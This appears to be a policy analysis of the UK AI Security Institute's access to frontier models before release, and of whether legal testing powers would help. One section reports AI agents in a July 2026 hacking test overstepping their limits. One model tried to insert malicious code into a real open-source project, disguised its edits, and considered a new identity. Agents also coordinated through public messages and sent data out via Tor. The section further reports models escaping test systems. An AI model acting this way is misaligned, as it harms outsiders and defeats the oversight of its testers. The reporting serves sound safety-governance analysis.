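| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Only what agencies share | None | Can test throughout development | Low |
| UK AISI | Safeguards, hacking, alignment | Through British security agencies | High, but needs consent | Weeks, sometimes too few | High, despite the July incident |
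| CAISI | Hacking, security of agents | Through the TRAINS Taskforce | High, but needs consent | Varies by agreement | High, though it publishes little on American models |
| METR | Long tasks, reviews of incidents | None known | Fairly high | By agreement | High among specialists |
| Apollo Research | Deception | None known | Moderate | By agreement | High among specialists |
| Irregular | Hacking | None known | Moderate | By agreement | Weakened by incidents in its tests |
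| Gray Swan | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | None known | Moderate | By agreement | High among specialists |

No private tester covers as wide a range of tests as UK AISI, but a developer can hire several. OpenAI, for example, hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Private testers cannot offer knowledge of state secrets, but American developers can get that help from their own government.

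The best thing UK AISI can offer developers is therefore the combination of attacking safeguards, studying a model's alignment and consulting intelligence agencies, with no fee to lose if the results are bad. With Astra, the private organisations found no serious jailbreak, while UK AISI recorded dozens of simulated attacks on outsiders. They were looking for different things, so this doesn't show that the institute is more skilled, but OpenAI would have learned less if it had used only the institute or only the private organisations.

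Private testers are also weaker substitutes for government institutes than they look. Developers often give outside evaluators limited access, technical information and time. A firm that depends on fees has a reason to accept those terms and avoid upsetting its customer. UK AISI also accepts short testing windows, though it worries about losing access rather than income.

### Why each extra tester is worth less

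Even an excellent tester may add little if others have already found most of the faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 25 serious weaknesses and that any competent team finds 40% of those that exist, at random. The developer's own staff find ten, which leaves 15. The first outside team also finds 40% of the 25, but some of those are already on the list, so on average it adds six. In general, with N weaknesses and a detection rate of p, the nth team adds

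N × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose also that finding each new weakness is worth £1 million to the developer, and that admitting an outside team costs it £3 million in staff time and the risk of leaks.

| Team | New weaknesses | Gain after costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| First outsider | 6.0 | £3.0m |
| Second outsider | 3.6 | £0.6m |
| Third outsider | 2.2 | −£0.8m |

If CAISI tests a model first, it is only just worthwhile for the developer to admit UK AISI as well. If a private firm then tests second, admitting UK AISI is no longer worth the trouble, even though its staff are as good as before. An American rule that puts American testers first would have a similar effect, even if it left British testers plenty of time.

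The example assumes that every team looks in the same places. A team with unusual methods could find weaknesses that others would miss, and its contribution would shrink much less as other testers joined. UK AISI therefore has more to gain from working on problems that others neglect, such as whether a model can hide its reasoning, than from being one more good team looking for jailbreaks.

### Why other governments get less

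Official status alone does not win a national institute access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like UK AISI in ten other countries, but Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to the three main developers' closed models.

If he was right, the Japanese, Korean, Canadian and Australian institutes did not have that access. His wording allows that one of them may have seen a model from a single company. Outsiders can't check, because developers publish no full list of the governments they give access to. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models, including the power to demand information, but there is no public evidence that it has had an invitation to test models before launch comparable to Britain's.

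These bodies do work with UK AISI. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the European Commission took part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which AISI reported in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Such exercises spread good methods, but participants can run them on models already on sale. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) describes an agreement signed in Canberra that May on shared research, common testing methods and possible staff exchanges, but does not mention access to models.

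Britain's alliance with the United States doesn't explain its advantage, since Australia and Canada also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group and have no comparable access. Market size alone doesn't explain it either, because the European Union has several times as many customers. But Britain has the world's third-largest AI market, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which may give companies some reason to keep its ministers happy.

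Political attention and an early start won Britain the promise of access. The heads of the three companies made it in May 2023, six months before UK AISI existed, so they can't have been responding to the institute's skill. The skill of its unusually large technical team probably helped to maintain the promise and widen it.

Latecomers cannot easily gain experience with unreleased models unless a developer gives them access, and a developer that already admits British and American testers has little to gain from admitting a third government's. UK AISI benefits from both obstacles now, but it would face them itself if it lost access for long enough.

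### What went wrong in July 2026

Developers also have to trust the institute with dangerous models, and in 2026 UK AISI gave them a reason to doubt it. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models to compare an established simulated network with a new one. Staff had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools.

In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions outside the exercise, some of which affected real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented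 it.

An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so Mythos 5's nine bad runs out of 43 are a poor guide to how often it would behave this way alone. The five models that stayed within bounds had only 44 runs between them. Even if those runs were independent, their true rate of bad runs could be as high as nearly 7%, at 95% confidence.

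On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour. But general monitoring caught the traffic, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. An agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although in others it misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

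AISI had some warning. In April it reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Three weeks before the incident, AISI described using advanced models to search its research platform for faulty settings. But such a search can easily miss a danger that staff have introduced on purpose, and in this case staff had chosen to allow internet access.

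### The repairs and their cost

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it changed how it runs them. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and new monitoring can block an action during a test. The institute also promised to check that the agent can solve each task as intended, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed the limits placed on it.

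The AI Security Institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation work. Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models had launched in the preceding nine weeks. Any developer that wanted the riskiest kind of hacking test before those launches would have had to look elsewhere for at least part of that time.

Restricting internet access may also have lasting drawbacks. Real attackers use the open internet, so a restricted test may underestimate what they could do with a model. The restrictions may also make the test easier for a model to recognise. The institute still made the right choice, because the people who maintain free software never agreed to take part in its experiments.

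### Whether developers should trust the institute less

The companies had similar accidents that summer. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, got onto the internet and searched for the answers to a benchmark. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited an outside service after Irregular misconfigured a test.

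Private testers are not obviously safer, because a specialist firm that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* quotes OpenAI as saying that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other laboratories that used the same testing environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models, all in tests built by one unnamed outside partner.

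UK AISI detected its incident unusually quickly, in three days, and published a report a week later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

On the other hand, the companies' accidents mostly began with a flaw or a faulty setting, whereas UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. A developer might reasonably worry more about poor judgment than about a technical error. The incident came only weeks after the institute published advice on containing dangerous tests. The programmer Simon Willison began his post on the incident with "It happened again", grouping the institute, which wants to set the standard for safe testing, with the companies that had already had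 accidents (Willison, 2026).

Disclosure limited the damage, because UK AISI explained its errors in enough detail for others to avoid them and warned GitHub, the site where the agent had acted, before publishing. It deserves slightly less credit for candour because the story could easily have come out anyway, since the malicious code was on a public website and a maintainer had already objected to it. But nothing forced UK AISI to publish the mistakes in its instructions and monitoring, or to ask METR for an independent review.

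The developers' later behaviour suggests they still trusted the institute a good deal. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra before launch. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the full records of the incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Anthropic may have held back Mythos 5.1 partly because of the incident, but its own accidents would have made that awkward to say.

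UK AISI probably lost the chance to present a government laboratory as a safer place for dangerous models than a private one. A developer comparing testers in August 2026 had little reason to rank UK AISI above or below the others on safety.

### What UK AISI can test without permission

If every developer stopped cooperating, UK AISI would still have plenty to do. It could buy access to released models like any other customer. It could also download open-weight models and, without needing permission, remove their safeguards, retrain them and study their internals. Most developers give it less access than that to their closed models.

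In a study published on 26 October 2026, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but further training could sometimes undo it. Testers can discover this only if they are able to train the model further.

Open models also help UK AISI estimate how long Britain has to prepare for a new danger. On hacking tasks, the best open models are four to seven months behind closed models. So if a closed model with a worrying new skill goes on sale in January, criminals may be able to download its equivalent between May and August.

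If early access had let UK AISI test the closed model a month before its launch, the government would have had five to eight months to prepare for the open version instead of four to seven. The extra month would have been useful, but the government would still have had most of its warning without the developer's help. Early access matters far more for harm from the closed model itself, because it provides the only warning before launch.

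However, the safeguards on a commercially available closed model can hide its capabilities, and breaking them takes time. For their study of unsanctioned attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues needed much more access than a customer gets. They used versions of eight models that had no hacking filters, and they read each model's full reasoning.

Those eight included Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had not tested before the model's launch on 1 September, and Claude Opus 5.5, which it reportedly had not tested before launch either. The study came out on 23 October, so Anthropic had given the institute deep access to both models within about seven weeks of Mythos 5.1's launch. That is too late to affect a launch, but it suggests that a developer may share a great deal after release even when it has shared nothing before.

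UK AISI also studies how people use AI, which requires less help from developers. It has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use and published experiments on political persuasion in *Science*. Ministers and the security agencies receive its results whether or not a company likes them.

The institute can also try to influence developers by publishing advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, dated 12 October 2026, sets out the controls that the institute thinks developers most urgently need, and says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute hopes that agreed good practice will later inform formal standards. Companies can ignore the advice, but they can't stop the institute from giving it, and a customer or an insurer might start to ask why a developer hasn't followed it.

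### The proposal for a British testing industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to go further in this direction. In November 2026, after the White House had shown how easily it could interrupt early access, they argued that the institute has much to offer beyond pre-release testing. They want it to help build a British AI assurance industry, which would check that AI systems are safe and work as intended.

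Under their plan, UK AISI would maintain Inspect as shared software for new testing firms. It would also help the government decide what testing to buy, especially for critical infrastructure, where they think some work should go to domestic firms. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could certify the firms that met the requirements. They also want the institute to take on neglected research, such as research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

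The plan would make Britain less vulnerable to decisions in Washington. A hospital or power company doesn't need the White House's permission to let a British firm test the AI system it has bought, using its own data and settings. Such tests can also catch problems that UK AISI would miss in a general test of the underlying model. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also think that Britain could gain influence over AI's development by leading the world in exporting AI assurance.

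The economic case is less certain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a forecast from Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's *Assuring Growth* that the world market could reach $276 billion by 2030. That figure includes tools for alignment, security, authentication and risk management as well as auditing, so independent testing of models would be only a part of it.

According to a government estimate, the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, compared with just over £1 billion now. Even over six years, that would require growth of about 65% a year. The government's £11 million innovation fund looks small by comparison.

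A domestic testing industry would do little to replace early access. A British firm that wanted to test an unreleased American model would need the same consent that UK AISI needs, and the White House could object just as easily. Firms would also give developers more alternatives to the institute. That may be good for safety, because more people would be looking for faults, but it would weaken any pressure UK AISI could apply by refusing its help.

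The institute might also find it harder to be impartial, because a body meant to help British testing firms grow may hesitate to report that one of them did poor work. Leaving certification to the UK Accreditation Service would reduce this conflict, though UK AISI would still help write the requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit deliberately, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

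Staffing is probably the most serious constraint, because new assurance firms would try to hire UK AISI's specialists at higher pay. The institute should therefore build up the assurance industry alongside its early testing and be slow to move its best red-teamers off that testing, since they would be hard to replace if access became more reliable again.

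## Whether a legal power to test would strengthen the testers

A law is the obvious remedy if developers can withdraw their goodwill and Washington can interrupt it. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, and penalise those that refuse. In the bargaining model, that would raise P, the penalty for refusing, which is now close to zero. Supporters expect this to turn UK AISI's expertise into lasting leverage. Opponents think it would damage the cooperation that the expertise depends on, or persuade companies not to sell their models in Britain.

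### What the Commons committee found

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Among other things, the framework lacks statutory powers for model access, independent checks on developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. A power of access would fill only the first of these gaps. The government could make Anthropic allow more time to test a model like Fable 5, but without a power to act on the results, it could not stop the launch.

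The first gap the committee identified is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. A regulator that could halt releases would need such a definition, because UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. Without one, each decision would depend on the judgment of whoever was in charge, and developers could fairly complain that they didn't know what standard they had to meet.

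Besides testing, the MPs suggest a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm might have some of the same effect as a testing law, since a developer that had turned away independent testers would find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care.

The committee notes that UK AISI "is not a regulator". It wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, informed by scientific institutions and accountable to Parliament. It also concedes that most of the companies building the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

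A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for legislation two months earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), has a section on regulators testing products before they reach the market. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee's concerns include discrimination and privacy, which need different tests from hacking or biological weapons. A single regulator for all of these would need many skills that UK AISI doesn't have.

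### The government's answer so far

Governments usually take about two months to respond formally to a committee report. The closest thing to an early reply came on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange, sets out four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Burnham suggested that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would give them closer access than UK AISI now has.

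Byrne welcomed the principles as similar to his committee's. He then asked whether the companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

| Gap identified by the committee | Government position by early December 2026 |
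|---|---|
| Statutory access to models | Offers UK AISI's help; the business secretary rejects compulsory testing |
| Independent verification | A principle for international agreement |
| Incident reporting | A principle for international agreement; the cyber bill requires reports of serious attacks |
| Controls on internal use | The prime minister warns about AI that builds itself, but his principles include no specific control |
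| Power to halt deployment | The principles call for an ability to step in, but don't specify a legal power |

The government's public messages have been inconsistent. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with UK AISI's £80 million. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests, because Britain might lose access to technology from abroad. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both statements.

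The two positions are compatible if Metreweli meant an international rule and Reynolds objected only to Britain acting alone. But ministers had been undecided for some time. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

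An earlier promise of legislation was also weaker than it sounded. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government agreed to bring in binding rules for the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. It would have made the institute harder for a later government to abolish, but developers could still have refused to let it test their models.

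### The amendment to the cyber bill

However, the government has proposed some powers over AI companies in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 12 October, Narayan told the Commons that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks, and that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled an amendment a week later.

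According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. An industry consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes much broader powers. Officials could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, and ministers could impose sanctions on companies that didn't comply.

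Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers often ask for broad powers to deal with a narrow problem.

The amendment would not automatically cover every frontier developer. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both count as a "critical supplier", wherever the developer is based. An American company could therefore come under the bill because a British power station used its model. A product built on an open-weight model could also count as a critical supplier.

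This is an awkward basis for testing before release, because no power station has bought a model that isn't yet on sale. The bill might still cover the model if the developer already counted as a critical supplier because of an older one. That would probably depend on the secondary legislation, as would the size of any penalty for a developer. For the bill as a whole, the Prime Minister's Office promises tougher fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

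Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and that 26 October was probably Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" it and would table a further amendment on government services.

If Smith's reading is right, the bill would give Britain its first power to test a frontier developer's models without the developer's consent. Reynolds' remarks suggest that ministers don't plan to use the power for general testing before launch. It might still help UK AISI in private, because a company that refused a reasonable request would have to consider whether ministers might change their minds.

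### Europe's power to evaluate models

The European Union already has a compulsory testing power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the provider's documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate risks that could affect the Union as a whole. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

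A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. UK AISI has no comparable powers over providers or their models.

A fine of that size could easily change a developer's decision. In the earlier worked example, a developer racing a rival would choose the full test if the expected penalty were more than £13 million. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is £600 million, so a 2.2% chance of paying it would be enough to make the company prefer the full test.

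The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. No evaluation under Article 92 seems to have become public since then. Four months is too short to conclude that the power doesn't work, especially as the Commission would normally ask for documents first. A power can also affect companies without being formally used, if they answer informal questions more fully because they know a demand could follow.

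Article 92 is better suited to investigating a model already on sale than to examining one before release. The Act's main duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market, and it has no general requirement for the AI Office to approve a model first. European officials could force a developer to let them examine a dangerous model and still learn about it later than British officials.

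### What developers might stop sharing

In 2025 developers voluntarily gave testers much more than their models. Anthropic, for example, shared a list of known weaknesses. A law can require a developer to hand over a model or a document, or to allow ten working days for testing, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer the flaw that worries her most. If a regulator could use her admission to block the launch, the company's lawyers would probably advise her to say nothing.

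Aviation has a partial answer to this problem. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly to NASA, though crimes and accidents are excluded. UK AISI could similarly keep what engineers tell it in confidence and pass on only findings above an agreed level of severity. But anonymity would be much weaker because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots.

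A resentful company might also do only the minimum, supplying the model on the last permitted day, answering questions slowly and claiming that the final version was not ready. The law would need to specify how long testers get, which versions they receive and what happens if the developer changes the model afterwards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* recommends leaving such details to expert authorities rather than fixing them in an Act of Parliament. That seems sensible, because an authority could close a loophole much faster than Parliament.

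To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a test finds 12 serious weaknesses when the developer is willing and 7 when the developer is unwilling.

- If a law made every developer unwilling, each test would find seven weaknesses. Voluntary testing would find more on average as long as developers agreed to more than seven tests in 12, or about 58%.
- If willing developers stayed willing and the law affected only those that would have refused, it would add seven weaknesses for every refusal and lose nothing.

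The main question is whether a law would damage relations with companies that already cooperate. These companies would still want to find faults before criminals did, which is a reason to expect most of the cooperation to survive. The parts most at risk are those that help the government more than the company, such as early warnings about abilities the company doesn't intend to remove.

Forcing developers to hand over a model also makes the government more responsible for what happens to it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, UK AISI was still repairing the testing systems from which agents had escaped that July. With an unconditional right of access, the institute could have demanded a more capable model before its systems were ready for it. Any law should therefore set security standards for the testers and let a developer delay the handover if the testers fall short.

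### Whether companies would leave Britain out

Reynolds' main objection is that a developer might respond to a testing law by keeping its model out of Britain. He could cite GovAI's study of 375 releases, which Smith also uses. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, relative to the United States. If those percentages cover the whole sample, they amount to about 26 releases in Britain and 41 in the EU.

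Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law requiring frontier developers to submit to tests, so such a law can't explain the British figure. Even if the AI Act caused the entire difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for only four releases in a hundred. Other European rules, such as those on privacy and competition, probably explain some of that difference. On the other hand, Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by avoiding it.

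A developer is more likely to launch late in Britain than to leave the country. In the earlier example, a ten-day delay during a race cost the developer £20 million worldwide. If Britain accounts for 4% of that, the developer could launch everywhere else on time, let UK AISI test the model for ten days, and then launch in Britain, obeying the law in full at a cost of only £0.8 million.

British customers would get a tested product, but the government would lose its advance warning. Foreign hackers could use the model against British hospitals during those ten days, while the hospitals' defenders waited for permission to use it. Smith makes a related point about PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. That October, somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in it. Defenders need access to models that can find such flaws as soon as attackers have it.

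A law could reduce this problem by letting approved defenders use a model while the tests continued, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first. It could also tie the start of testing to the first launch anywhere in the world. The second rule would restore the warning, but it would give a developer that cared little about Britain a stronger reason to stay away.

### If Washington objects

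The White House's request that developers withhold models from UK AISI is the hardest case for a British testing law. Under such a law, one government would require a developer to share a model while another asked it not to. If the American request was only a preference, the law would help, because the company could tell Washington that it had no choice. Washington would also have to accept that an American company might lose its British customers by complying with the request.

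The law would probably fail, though, if American officials were determined. In June they cut off Anthropic's foreign users almost at once, while Britain can threaten only the company's British business. A developer forced to choose would obey its home government. A delay in testing would then become a breach of British law, and ministers would have to decide whether to ban a product that British companies relied on.

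It is unclear what the American rules require. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and that outsiders did not know whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, American officials can't easily object to compulsory testing on principle, though they may still object to a foreign government requiring it.

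An agreement between the two governments would deal with this problem better than a British law could. It could guarantee British testers a minimum testing period before launch, or let both countries test at once. But it would last only as long as both governments wanted it to. The agreement would make interference from Washington less likely, while a law would bind a reluctant developer.

### Models that never go on sale

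Most proposals for compulsory testing take effect when a company releases a model, so a company could avoid the tests by using its best model only for its own work, such as writing software or designing the next model. In a letter that the prime minister quoted to MPs on 30 November, UK AISI warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

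An internal model can still cause harm. Someone could steal it, or it could act outside its instructions on the company's networks or pass hidden faults on to its successors. The business committee therefore lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap. The EU's AI Act covers this only in part, because its explanatory text generally exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU.

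A strict rule for releases could make the problem worse. If testing delays a launch but not internal use, a developer has slightly more reason to keep a powerful model to itself. The law could instead base the duty on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, so that testing starts before the company uses the model.

Britain could enforce such a rule against work done in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It would struggle to enforce the rule against a model that was in an American data centre and had no British customers, because it would have no sales to suspend and its inspectors would need American permission to enter the building. Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside laboratories would suit internal models better, but at American sites it would also need the consent of the companies or their government.

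UK AISI can test open-weight models without permission once they are public, but by then nobody can recall them. Metreweli's proposal for access before release covers these models too, and the business committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A legal power to test would be most valuable for open-weight models if Britain could apply it to the developer before release. But many of the leading open models come from China, where Britain has even less influence than in the United States.

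### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of legal powers often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is respected for its science and can also refuse to let a company sell a drug. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that these strengths reinforced each other: Congress, doctors and the public supported the agency's powers because of its scientific reputation, and companies took its scientific opinions seriously because it could refuse approval.

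The thalidomide case shows how this worked. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve any new drug before it went on sale.

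Kelsey needed both her expertise and the law. With less expertise she might have accepted the company's evidence, and the company could have ignored her objections and launched the drug if the law had not let her block it. UK AISI can assess a company's evidence as she did, but it cannot block a release. The FDA's reputation later grew along with its power, which weakens the claim that compulsion must ruin a technical body's reputation.

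Carpenter also describes how the FDA influences companies without refusing a drug. Companies abandon weak drugs early because they expect the FDA to reject them, and they design trials around what it considers good evidence. UK AISI has a little influence over how developers test their models through Inspect, but a developer has no reason to abandon a model because it expects the institute to dislike the results.

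The comparison fails in several ways, and the most important for Britain is market size. The United States is the world's largest market for medicines, so few drug companies can ignore the FDA, and no foreign government can order them to. A British AI regulator would be more like the drug regulator of a medium-sized country, which often receives applications after the FDA does.

Drugs and AI models also differ as products. A drug is the same molecule during the trial and in the pharmacy, while a developer can change a model or its safeguards overnight. Drug trials take years and measure agreed outcomes in patients. By contrast, Anthropic released three generations of Mythos between June and November 2026, and experts still disagree about what a good score on a model test means. A drug does little harm to the public while it stays in the company's laboratory, which may not be true of an AI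 model.

The 1938 rule may be a better model for AI than the modern one. A developer could submit its system and launch it after a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, unless the regulator gave a specific reason to wait. That would limit delays and stop a short-staffed regulator from holding up every launch. The regulator would need only enough staff to examine the most worrying models closely.

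### Who should hold the power

UK AISI has not asked for a legal power to test, and in its October advice to developers it said it did not want to mandate requirements. It may genuinely prefer cooperation, but it is also part of the government and can't easily campaign for a law that ministers oppose. It is listed as one of the issuers of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release on the government's measures of 12 October.

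The Tony Blair Institute opposes making UK AISI a regulator because that would threaten its status as "a trusted, independent technical body". According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies harm. This would avoid the problem, because UK AISI could do the tests while the regulator dealt with refusals and decided how to act on the results.

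This arrangement seems better than giving the institute both jobs. Its researchers could keep working with a developer's engineers without also deciding whether to fine the company, and the regulator could act on a bad finding without worrying about a joint paper. Developers would still know that a serious finding could reach the regulator, so the separation would keep them candid only if the law limited what the institute had to pass on. The regulator would also need a few technical experts of its own, or it would depend on UK AISI as heavily as UK AISI now depends on the companies.

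Any body with these powers would have to answer to Parliament, and UK AISI's recent record of doing so is poor. Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained on 7 September that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date during the parliamentary recess, when MPs would be unavailable. Byrne wrote to its director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

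The institute spent much of that time dealing with the aftermath of its July incident, which may explain some of the delay. It gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs had asked the companies how they worked with the institute, so they could compare the two sides' answers.

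One hearing is not enough to oversee a body whose most important work is confidential. Because ministers refuse to give a "running commentary", MPs can't tell how often developers refuse access, and they would need to know that to judge whether a law is necessary. Every six months, UK AISI could publish how many models it had asked to test, how many it received before launch and how many days it had with those on average. It could start doing this without naming any company and without a new law.
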